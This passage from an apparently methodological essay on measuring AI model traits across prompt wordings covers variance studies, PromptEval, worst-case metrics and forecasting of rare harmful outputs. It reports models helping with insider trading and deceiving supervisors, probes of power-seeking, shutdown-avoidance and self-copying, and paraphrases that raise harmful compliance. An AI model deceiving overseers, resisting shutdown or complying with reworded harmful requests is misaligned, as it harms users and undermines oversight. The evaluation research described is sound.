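Each word stands for a variance, and a product such as item × judge stands for an interaction, here how much judges disagree about particular items. Without the item and judge terms, this is the formula for wordings and runs given above. Each source of variance shrinks only when the evaluator samples more of that source, so adding items does not reduce the wording and judge terms.

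The G study used 141 replies written by four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Disagreement between the judges was the largest variance component. Differences between items within a category contributed 20.8% of the variance, the item × judge interaction 16.7%, the wording × judge interaction 12.4%, and wording alone less than 0.5%. Changing the wording thus had little consistent effect on the overall score, but it raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

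Messing then compared 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each, with the same 141 items, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design but reduce the error by only another 5%, because most of the money would go on repeats, which were already a minor source of error.

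This study varied the wording of the judges' instructions but kept the tested models' replies fixed. It therefore doesn't show how the four models would have responded to reworded hazardous requests, or that wording barely matters for safety scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the general point that a design can't estimate the effect of something it holds constant. Repeated runs of one prompt, for example, can't measure the effect of rewording it.

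Which terms matter also depends on the claim. If a wording makes every model ten points more sycophantic, it shifts each model's average but leaves the gaps between models intact. For a claim about one model's level of sycophancy, that shift is an error. For a claim that one model is more sycophantic than another, only the model × wording interaction counts, provided both models receive the same wordings. Anand works out what this implies for judges. Reliability is the share of variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the systems, and with a single judge it can never exceed

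system / (system + system × judge)

however many items the evaluator adds. The same algebra applies to wordings. A sycophancy test with 10,000 questions and one fixed instruction has a ceiling on its reliability that another 10,000 questions cannot raise, but a second instruction can.

Reliability figures of this kind fall when the things being compared are alike. In one of Zhu's experiments, a judge that erred on 4.72% of its verdicts produced a coefficient of 0.5223, and error-free verdicts on the same answers produced 0.5231. Simulations with that error rate gave coefficients from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A low reliability for an honesty score across ten frontier models could therefore mean that the test is poor or that the models are about equally honest. The standard error does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how much the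 models differ.

### Estimating a whole distribution cheaply

An average doesn't show how a model's scores are distributed across prompt variants, and measuring the full distribution takes many answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so running every question under 100 prompt templates takes about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the distribution from a small fraction of those answers.

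Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval first picks cells at random, keeping the number per row and per column roughly equal, and runs the model only on those. It then fits a statistical model to the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where a describes how well the template works and b how hard the question is. In the simplest version, every template has its own a. In others, a depends on features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of its meaning. The method uses the fitted probabilities to fill in the empty cells. A template's estimated score is the number of correct answers observed plus the sum of the predicted probabilities for the rest, divided by the number of questions. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives the distribution, from which an evaluator can read off the mean, the median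 or any other quantile.

The gain comes from sharing information between rows. Suppose the language model gets four out of ten questions right under one template, but typically gets only two of those ten right under other templates. The first template's score is low because it happened to be paired with hard questions. The fitted model will therefore give it a high value of a and predict a good score on the questions it was never paired with.

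Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and two other benchmarks. All versions of it estimated the distribution better than simple averages of the observed answers. It could estimate quantiles across the 100 MMLU templates from about as many answers as two full template runs produce. The median was accurate with as few as 200 answers per task, but the extreme quantiles, which matter for worst-case performance, needed more. In the full data, the best and worst templates for a single subject typically differed by around ten percentage points for most of the 15 open models. Averaging over all 57 subjects concealed much of this variation, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template.

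PromptEval was built for right and wrong answers, but it can handle any score between fixed limits. The researchers also used it with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using 100 wordings of the judge's instructions and about 2% of the possible evaluations. The ranking of the four judged models changed in 36% of the wordings.

PromptEval's formula contains no interaction between template and question, so it assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. This is a concern for trait evaluation, because a deferential wording might increase sycophancy about a user's poem but not about a sum the user got wrong. A generalizability study would estimate this item × wording interaction, whereas PromptEval would ignore it when estimating scores for untested template-question pairs. The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge on the true distribution assumes that the formula is correct.

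Later papers apply similar models to related problems. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of a judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typing error, its own sensitivity and thresholds, which is more flexible than a single number per template. The quality of the judged text stays the same across versions. Keller and colleagues fitted a related family of models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Neither paper settles how to choose the set of prompts in the first place, a question Maia Polo and colleagues explicitly left open.

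### The argument from personality psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts behaviour in another, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3, and many readers took this as evidence against broad traits. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that critics were expecting too much of single acts. A whole exam can predict another exam even when single questions predict each other poorly. When he had people record their feelings and behaviour over several weeks, one day predicted another poorly, but an average over many days predicted the average over other days well.

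The arithmetic behind this is the Spearman–Brown formula. If single observations correlate at r, the average of n of them has a reliability of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If single observations correlate at r = 0.2, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71 and the average of thirty has a reliability of 0.88. Reliability rises because averaging keeps the part of behaviour that is the same in every observation and reduces the part that varies.

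Epstein's argument requires little stability from one observation to the next, as recent data on people's writing show. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three posts each from different forums, on 26 psychological scales. Only about 26% of the variance was between people. The other 74%, which includes measurement error, was between posts by the same person, and the paper takes this as evidence that momentary states matter more than traits. But at r = 0.26, an average over 20 posts would have a reliability of 0.88, so Epstein could have accepted the figure and drawn a different conclusion. Even a stable average need not measure the trait its scale is named after, however. When the study scored the posts from two different sets of text features, the two scores for the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average.

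William Fleeson's work in 2001 changed the average to one over a person's momentary states. He asked people several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they had just been behaving. Most of them acted in both quite introverted and quite extraverted ways within the same few days, but the centre of each person's distribution stayed nearly the same from one part of the study to the next. Fleeson proposed that the trait is this density distribution of momentary states. A more extraverted person spends more time in extraverted states but still spends some time in introverted ones.

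Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, apply the argument to language models. They write that a model asked about authority in ten ways may give ten different answers, but that the mean and variance of those answers reveal an underlying tendency. They support this mainly by analogy with human questionnaires, and are more interested in the gap between a model's extreme answers than in the mean.

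If wording is noise, the case for averaging over paraphrases is at least as strong as the case for averaging over days, because situations change from day to day but are supposed to stay the same across paraphrases. However, Epstein's correlations compared people with one another. To copy his test, an evaluator would have to give many models one set of wordings, then a second set, and check that the two sets of averages rank the models in the same order. The evaluator cannot establish this from a single model's average, however small its standard error.

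In Fleeson's view, a trait is a distribution, and the mean is only one of its properties. Models A and B have the same mean but different distributions, so Fleeson would have to say that they differ in character. His view favours reporting the whole distribution, as PromptEval does, with the mean as a summary.

### Prompts have no natural population

Epstein's participants lived through their days whether or not a psychologist recorded them, but there is no comparable set of prompt wordings to sample from. Nobody can list every way to phrase a request or say how likely each one is, so critics can object that an "expected score over prompts" is an expectation over a distribution the evaluator made up.

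This objection has some force in practice. Messing treats prompt variants as random draws to generalise to all the prompts an evaluator might have drawn. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, do the same with several prompting strategies when they analyse how 16 models rate mathematics lessons. But researchers choose such prompts deliberately or have a language model generate them, rather than drawing them from a list. The population is then whatever prompts the same writer or model would have gone on to produce, and these may not resemble what users type.

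The choice of weights can change the average substantially. If 1% of users' requests use the wording that makes model B comply, B's average compliance is 1%, and if 40% do, it is 40%. Model C's average could be anything from 0% to 20%. Only model A has the same average under every set of weights, because its score is already invariant. Anand found that reliability similarly depends on the population of judges. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the highest reliability a single judge could reach was 0.60 if the population included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and 0.80 if it contained only six current models.

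Defenders of the average can reply that the purpose of the evaluation determines which population of prompts to average over. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will comply with harmful requests can sample phrasings from its own logs, which weights each phrasing by how often its users write it. Educational testing has worked this way for decades without a list of all possible arithmetic questions. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference handbook, distinguishes a test's reliability for one particular sample of items from its reliability over many other random sets of items.

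An evaluator must still decide which differences between prompts to average over. Li and Ni (2026) offer a rule in *Measured or Real?*. A feature goes into the average if the reported result doesn't specify it and its versions are interchangeable, such as the wording of an instruction or the order of the answer options. If the result does specify it, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies two solved examples in the prompt, each version gets its own score. The evaluator decides this before the analysis and, when unsure, keeps the versions separate, because separating versions that turn out to agree only loses some statistical power. By this rule, "How do I pick a lock?" and "Explain how to pick a lock" can share an average, while a request that begins "I'm locked out" should probably have its own.

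This reply makes the average well defined, but the trait it measures is relative to a population, much as Ward and colleagues speak of a consistent character only on an input distribution. Two evaluators who report 1% and 40% for model B do not contradict each other if they averaged over different populations. Neither number measures how compliant B is independently of a population.

### Opposite effects can cancel

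If a blunt wording lowers a model's sycophancy score by 20 points and a polite one raises it by 20, the two changes cancel in the average. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that the model responds to tone.

Li and Ni found a case of this when comparing two small models on 2,365 science questions, with 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. With no solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two examples, Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points. The pooled average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which is wrong for anyone who uses the models without examples. Across four benchmarks they found 16 such reversals, and in 15 of them the pooled comparison gave a single winner. Most involved Llama-3.2-3B, whose drop on the science questions disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a chat, so the number of reversals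 may reflect a quirk of that model more than a general pattern among models.

A pooled score can be highly reliable even when the rankings it averages tend to disagree. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares nine ways of ranking 15 models by persuasiveness. One of them, called Reduce Meat, had a pooled reliability of 0.82, but the rankings from its two personas had a correlation of −0.30.

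Cancellation is sometimes appropriate. If half of a chatbot's users are blunt and half are polite, the average correctly gives the mean sycophancy across all users. Questionnaire designers rely on cancellation when they balance items worded in opposite directions, so that a habit of agreeing with everything adds nothing to the total. But it is a mistake to apply the average to one group of users, or to conclude from it that the groups do not differ.

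The remedy is to publish more than the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can mask instability, and proposes reporting expected accuracy over paraphrases alongside a strict figure and a best-case one. Between-prompt variance also helps reveal instability, since it is large whenever wordings push a model's score in opposite directions. But it doesn't show which users are affected. To find that out, the evaluator has to suspect in advance that tone matters and report separate averages for blunt and polite wordings.

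### The evaluator can move the average

An evaluator can change the average by choosing which wordings to include. Leaving out the one wording on which model B complies lowers its average from 10% to 0%. Keeping that wording but adding 90 paraphrases of the other nine lowers the average to 1% and makes the test look more thorough.

This can happen even when the evaluator is honest. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in models' outputs, compared its standard prompt with five handwritten paraphrases that changed the verb and the terms for the creature and the planet. One model's mean score was 5.16 with the standard prompt and higher with every paraphrase, ranging from 5.27 to 7.97. Including the paraphrases in the average would have made this model look more inventive than it did with the standard prompt alone. Each paraphrase had only ten responses per model, so some of the difference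 may be noise.

The choice of which variants count as valid can overturn a conclusion about how much wording matters. When Messing analysed MMLU with four wordings, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all prompt-related effects together explained 2.7% of the variance. He had excluded a fifth wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained to 70%. Messing had a good reason to exclude it, since his rules require every variant to keep the same answer format. But a less scrupulous evaluator could find a plausible reason to exclude almost any inconvenient wording after seeing its score.

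A single prompt is even easier to manipulate than an average over several. Messing estimated how much a developer would gain by submitting 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is proportional to the noise in the measurement. With one judge and one wording of its instructions, the estimated gain was 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale. Averaging over five wordings and three judges reduced it by 43%, to 32 points.

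That figure assumes that the benchmark's operator fixes the wordings and the developer can't change them. Averaging gives much less protection when the person who writes the prompt ensemble has an interest in the score. In that case, the evaluator can commit to the ensemble and the exclusion rules before seeing any results, or let an outside party draw the wordings, and can publish the score for each wording so that readers can apply their own weights. These precautions would help with any statistic computed from a set of prompts, because leaving out B's one bad wording hides it from all such statistics. Padding the set with harmless paraphrases, by contrast, affects only the average and other measures that depend on how common a score is, so it can't lower the highest compliance rate in the set.

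## What do the worst case and the range add?

The imaginary models A and B have the same average compliance, but their worst cases differ because all of B's failures fall on one wording in ten.

For sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, the worst case is the highest true average score among the prompt variants (the maximum). For honesty, it is the lowest (the minimum). The range is the maximum minus the minimum. Quantiles describe positions between these extremes. For example, 90% of variants score at or below the 90th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile.

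The range measures steadiness, not level. A model that always complies has a range of zero, and so does a model that always refuses.

### More wordings, wider range

Adding prompt variants can widen the observed range but cannot narrow it, because a new variant cannot lower the maximum or raise the minimum. If one team tests a model on five wordings and another tests a different model on 100, the second range will probably be wider even if both models are equally sensitive to wording.

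Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took a set of everyday user requests, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and gave all eleven wordings to seven models, which are now old. A judge model estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reply from GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama-2-70B-chat, they then computed the average gap between the best and worst score across all possible subsets of the eleven wordings at each subset size. The last column of the table gives the expected range, in standard deviations, of the same number of draws from a normal distribution.

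| Wordings per request | Average gap, Llama-2-70B-chat (points) | Expected range, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 2.33 |
| 11 | 45.5 | 3.17 |

The eleventh wording still added 1.3 points to the gap, although Cao and colleagues conclude that the gap levels off and that ten paraphrases are enough. The two columns grow almost exactly in proportion, and the expected range of a normal distribution grows without limit as the sample gets larger. A win probability is bounded, so the gap must level off at some point, but there is no sign in these figures that it does so near eleven.

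Two ranges are comparable only if they come from ensembles of the same size. If the sizes differ, an evaluator can draw many random subsets of the smaller size from the larger ensemble and average their ranges. The evaluator can also report quantiles. The 90th percentile of a sample estimates the 90th percentile of the population, so adding wordings makes the estimate more precise, whereas it tends to widen the range.

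Random sampling of replies also widens the range. Suppose an evaluator runs model A 20 times on each of ten wordings, and its true rate is 10% on all of them. Some observed rates will be higher than others by chance. On average, the highest will be about 21% and the range about 20 points, although the true range is zero. With 1,000 runs per wording, the highest rate would average about 11.5%. A remedy that needs fewer runs is to find the worst wording with one batch and then measure its rate again with a fresh batch.

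### How many wordings would catch a rare failure?

If a fraction f of wordings triggers a failure, the probability that J randomly chosen wordings include none of them is

(1 − f)ᴶ

If 1% of wordings trigger the failure, a random sample of 100 wordings has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. For a sample of 300, the chance is about 5%. Both figures assume that a triggering wording produces the failure every time. If it does so in only one run out of ten, and the evaluator runs each wording once, 300 wordings will show no failure about 74% of the time.

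An evaluator who tests 300 random wordings and finds no failure can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of wordings in the population reliably trigger one. More generally, the highest of 300 true scores has a 95% chance of being at or above the population's 99th percentile. It is therefore a cautious estimate of that percentile, but it does not show how high scores go among the worst 1% of wordings. PromptEval can reduce the number of evaluations needed to estimate such a percentile.

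All of this depends on drawing the wordings at random from a stated population. If a single language model writes all 300 paraphrases, it may never write the triggering wordings.

### An insider-trading scenario in 200 wordings

One experiment shows how much failure rates can vary with a prompt's wording. It used a published scenario in which GPT-4, under pressure, had engaged in insider trading and deceived its supervisors. The researchers generated 200 variants that they considered equivalent to the original prompt: 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran the original prompt and each variant 100 times on each model. The violation rate was the percentage of runs in which the model helped with insider trading instead of refusing.

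| Model | Violations across wordings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None on any wording |
| Llama 2 | Rising as prompts approach the published length, and still high for much longer ones |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 | Highest around the published prompt, lower for much shorter and much longer ones |
| Qwen 3 | 0% for much shorter prompts, about 30% for slightly shorter ones |
| Llama 3 | Over 85% on the published prompt, 1% on shorter ones |

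An average over these wordings depends heavily on their lengths. An evaluator who wrote only much shorter variants would report that Qwen 3 never violates, and one who wrote only slightly shorter variants would report about 30%. The published prompt barely affects an average over all 201 wordings, since Llama 3's rate of 85% on it adds only about 0.4 percentage points. But an evaluator who used only that prompt, as people who reuse a benchmark normally do, would conclude that Llama 3 nearly always helps with insider trading. The worst case gives the same impression, and only the separate scores show which wordings lead to violations.

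For Claude Sonnet 4, the average, the worst case and the range are all zero, so the choice between them makes no difference. Zero violations in 100 runs of a single wording is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% for that wording.

The researchers suspect that the published prompt entered some models' training data and became a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to detect. The original data set contained a marker string that developers could use to keep it out of training. The researchers did not test their suspicion, which would require comparing the published scenario with similar unpublished ones.

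A much shorter prompt may also leave out details that pressure the model to trade, which would make the situation easier and not just reword it. But missing details would not explain why violations also fell for much longer prompts in Claude Haiku 3 and similar models. The experiment, reported in a forum post, covers a single scenario, so it cannot show how often failures cluster like this. It does show that an average over 200 wordings can hide a cluster of failures, and that testing only a few wordings of the wrong length can miss it.

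### The worst template and the worst wording of each question

"Worst case" has two meanings when a test contains many questions. An evaluator can apply each template to the whole test and report the template with the lowest score. Or the evaluator can find the lowest score for each question separately, possibly under a different wording each time, and average those. For N questions, with c(q, v) as the score on question q under wording v, the two are

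worst template = minimum over v of (1/N) Σ c(q, v)

worst wording per question = (1/N) Σ (minimum over v of c(q, v))

The per-question worst case can never be higher than the per-template worst case, and it can be far lower. Suppose there are ten questions and ten templates, and each template makes the model fail a different question. The model scores 90% under every template, so the range between templates is zero. But it fails each question under one template and passes it under the other nine, so the per-question worst case is 0% and the best case is 100%.

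Cao and colleagues argue for the per-question version because chatbot users usually type one request in one wording, rather than a fixed instruction followed by a changing input, and have no test set for comparing wordings. On this measure, Llama-2-70B-chat's chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo averaged 29.2% over all wordings, 9.4% over the worst wording of each request and 54.9% over the best. The difference between the best and worst averages is the 45.5 points in the table above.

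Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a larger one in *The Wording Effect*. They took 500 questions from each of three tests of mathematics and general knowledge and had a language model reword them. Some rewordings changed the style or a name, others had a chef or a detective ask the question, and others reorganised the text. A second model discarded any rewording it judged to have a different correct answer, which left about 20 per question. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered each version once at temperature zero, and another model marked the answers.

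Here the worst case is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording, and the best case is the percentage it answers correctly under at least one. The gap between them averages 74.7 percentage points over the 24 combinations of model and test. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%.

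Changing the prompt for a whole test would probably move the score by much less than 74.7 points. When Maia Polo and colleagues ran 100 templates over whole MMLU subjects, the best and worst scores typically differed by around ten points. Thakur and colleagues, using other models and much freer rewordings, found per-question gaps on MMLU of 73.6 to 83.8 points. The comparison is therefore rough, but the method of calculation alone can produce a large difference. Phi-4 would get its worst-case score on an actual test only if someone happened to choose a wording it fails on for every question that has one. The 38.2% is better understood as the share of problems that Phi-4 solves under every phrasing tried.

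The per-question worst case is also very sensitive to measurement errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, a model that answers all 21 versions of every question correctly will have a worst-case score of only about 65%, because one rejection is enough to fail a question. Thakur and colleagues did not check their judge or their filter against human readers. When they used another model, Qwen3-30B, to generate, filter and mark the rewordings, the average gap fell to about 60 points. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the size of the gap.

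Some rewordings may have altered the problem itself, since the transformations include removing content and adding ambiguity. The most damaging one, which splits a problem into a series of smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the abridged example that Thakur and colleagues print, the smaller questions are about the thickness of four books but give no measurements, and Phi-4 answered that it lacked information. If the full rewording also left out the measurements, that answer was correct.

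The number of wordings per question varied from 3 to 92, with more on the multiple-choice test, so the gaps on the three tests are not strictly comparable either. When Thakur and colleagues used all the rewordings, a model's answer changed between right and wrong on 67.2% of questions. They found 74% of those cases with five random rewordings per question, and 30% with a single rewording.

Comparing models can help show how far a worst wording reflects the model or the wording itself. Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. They conclude that fragility is a property of the rephrasing, not the model. Cao and colleagues found little agreement about particular wordings. Their three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and for all seven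 models the figure was close to zero. Both findings can be true, because a kind of rewording can be hard for every model on average while the worst paraphrase of a given request differs from model to model. Noise would also reduce the overlap, since which of eleven imprecise scores is lowest depends partly on chance.

Cao and colleagues also tried to predict the worst wording without testing it. Neither a prompt's probability under the model nor the model's internal activations helped much. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat the two wordings of a request on which it had performed best and worst, it picked the better one 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An evaluator who wants the worst case therefore has to run the prompts.

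### Forecasting beyond the prompts tested

A deployed model may receive billions of requests, too many to test in advance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the worst case among untested prompts. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

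A small test may contain no failures, so counting them gives too little to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues instead use a query's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its p of 0.001 is still useful for extrapolation. The forecast then takes five steps.

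1. Estimate p for each of the tested queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the tested queries reaches each one. With 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to 1/1,000 and the tenth highest to 10/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log(fraction) = aψ + b.
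5. Follow the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line in step 4 is approximately straight far enough into the tail. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

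Suppose 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Between the two, −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The line continues as follows.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest expected p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% | Tested |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | Tested |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% | Forecast |

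Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the true maximum in samples of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a distribution to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

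Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed answer that contained the dangerous information. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring a trait. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no tested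 prompt had raised that probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. However, a sales assistant and a medical assistant are in different situations, so the forecasts are more about the worst situation than the worst wording.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption. The line also holds only if the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail, and with so few scores, an unlucky sample can tilt it. Pernice and Aranguri add that the pattern may come more from how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a data set than from how one model's replies vary in a given scenario. If so, a steeper line for one set of prompts does not necessarily mean the model has a more dangerous disposition.

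Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the cost of estimating very small probabilities from whole replies. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then sample from that version and correct for the difference. Each harmful reply counts with the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

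A harmful reply that is 100 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original model counts as 1/100 of a reply. Averaging these values over all samples, with harmless replies counting as zero, gives the original model's rate of harmful replies. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues then had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million when the request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% when it read "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" Estimates near one in a million are hard to verify, and picking the worst of 25 paraphrases tends to select overestimates, but the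 researchers also checked with fresh, ordinary samples. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The original produced at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests, and the worst paraphrase did so for 61%.

To predict the worst case on untested prompts, they randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the fraction of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

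1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions closely followed the simulated deployment in the researchers' plot, but the researchers report no error figure.

Angell and colleagues present this as an application of extreme value theory, but they make no assumption about the shape of the tail. Their forecast is therefore safer within the range they have observed but useless beyond it, because for any τ above the highest probability in the test set, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many prompts follow. Jones and colleagues can forecast a prompt worse than any they have seen, but only by assuming that the straight line continues beyond their data.

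The random split also made the task easier. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request in the simulated deployment also appeared in the test set in other wordings. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of requests already tested, which is what an evaluator of prompt sensitivity needs, but it is much weaker evidence for predictions about new requests.

### Is the worst case a trait?

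Some words for character seem to refer to the worst case. Nobody would call a cashier honest if she stole one day in ten. By the same reasoning, a model that gives out dangerous instructions whenever a request has a certain wording is not reliably safe, however rare that wording is. On this view, a trustworthy model behaves well on every wording, whereas an average lets good behaviour on nine wordings make up for bad behaviour on the tenth.

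A cashier earns her reputation in the situations that come up at work, not in every situation someone could invent. If an evaluator may search all possible prompts, the worst case stops distinguishing between models, because a long enough search can make most of them look bad. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare to occur in use, and can also miss behaviour when they look in the wrong place. The worst case is informative only once the evaluator states which prompts count, so it depends on the choice of population, as the average does. It is less sensitive to how the prompts are weighted, since giving a bad wording less weight does not change the worst case unless the weight falls to zero.

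The worst score in a test is therefore best treated as a one-sided bound on the true worst case. If a model complied 40% of the time on some wording, and fresh runs confirm the figure, the model can behave at least that badly, which may be reason enough to delay a release. The model could still behave worse on other wordings, and the worst score is likely to get worse as the evaluator tries more of them.

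A high quantile is a better candidate for describing a trait than the worst case. "On 99% of the ways our users phrase this request, the model complies less than 2% of the time" describes the model and a population of prompts, and further testing makes the estimate more precise without steadily raising it. A high quantile also distinguishes models A and B, which the average does not, because the 95th percentile is 10% for A and 100% for B. The range instead measures sensitivity to wording, which a model can have whether it is mostly honest or mostly dishonest.

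## What would it take to show that a trait measure is invariant?

Under the invariance definition, an evaluator credits a model with a trait only after testing for invariance, and each kind of invariance needs a different test. Enough repeated runs on each wording can support a claim of score invariance, which concerns only one model's scores. Testing measurement invariance takes many respondents with different levels of the underlying trait, because it concerns how scores relate to that trait.

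### Showing that two wordings agree

Suppose a model gives a sycophantic reply in 2 of 20 runs on one wording and in 6 of 20 on another. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 44. The interval includes zero, so a standard significance test finds no significant difference, and a hasty evaluator may report that the wordings agree. Yet the data fit a difference of 40 points as well as they fit no difference. A significance test assumes that the wordings agree unless there is enough evidence against it, so the fewer runs an evaluator does, the more easily the wordings will seem to agree.

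Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. To do this, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate. The table applies a 5-point margin to three imaginary results.

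| Runs per wording | Sycophancy rates | 95% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% and 30% | −4 to 44 | No | 0 to 40 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 10% and 12% | −0.7 to 4.7 | No | −0.3 to 4.3 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10% and 12% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes |

In the last row, the wordings are equivalent even though the difference between them is statistically significant, because 10,000 runs are enough to detect a difference too small to matter. With a small sample, the evaluator may be unable to show equivalence even when the observed rates are identical. If both rates are 10%, the evaluator needs about 195 runs per wording before the interval fits inside the margin.

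The evaluator has to base the margin on the intended claim. For example, a claim about which country a model's values resemble requires a margin smaller than the gaps between countries. The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who already knows that the interval ends at 4.3 can find a reason to prefer a margin of 5.

For questionnaires, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests rerunning the whole test until the average score is precise enough. With answers from 1 to 5, for example, the evaluator could stop once the 95% interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average. This rule is sensible for one wording, but the difference between two wordings includes the uncertainty of both. Its 90% interval would be about ±0.24, so even two identical averages could not pass an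 equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

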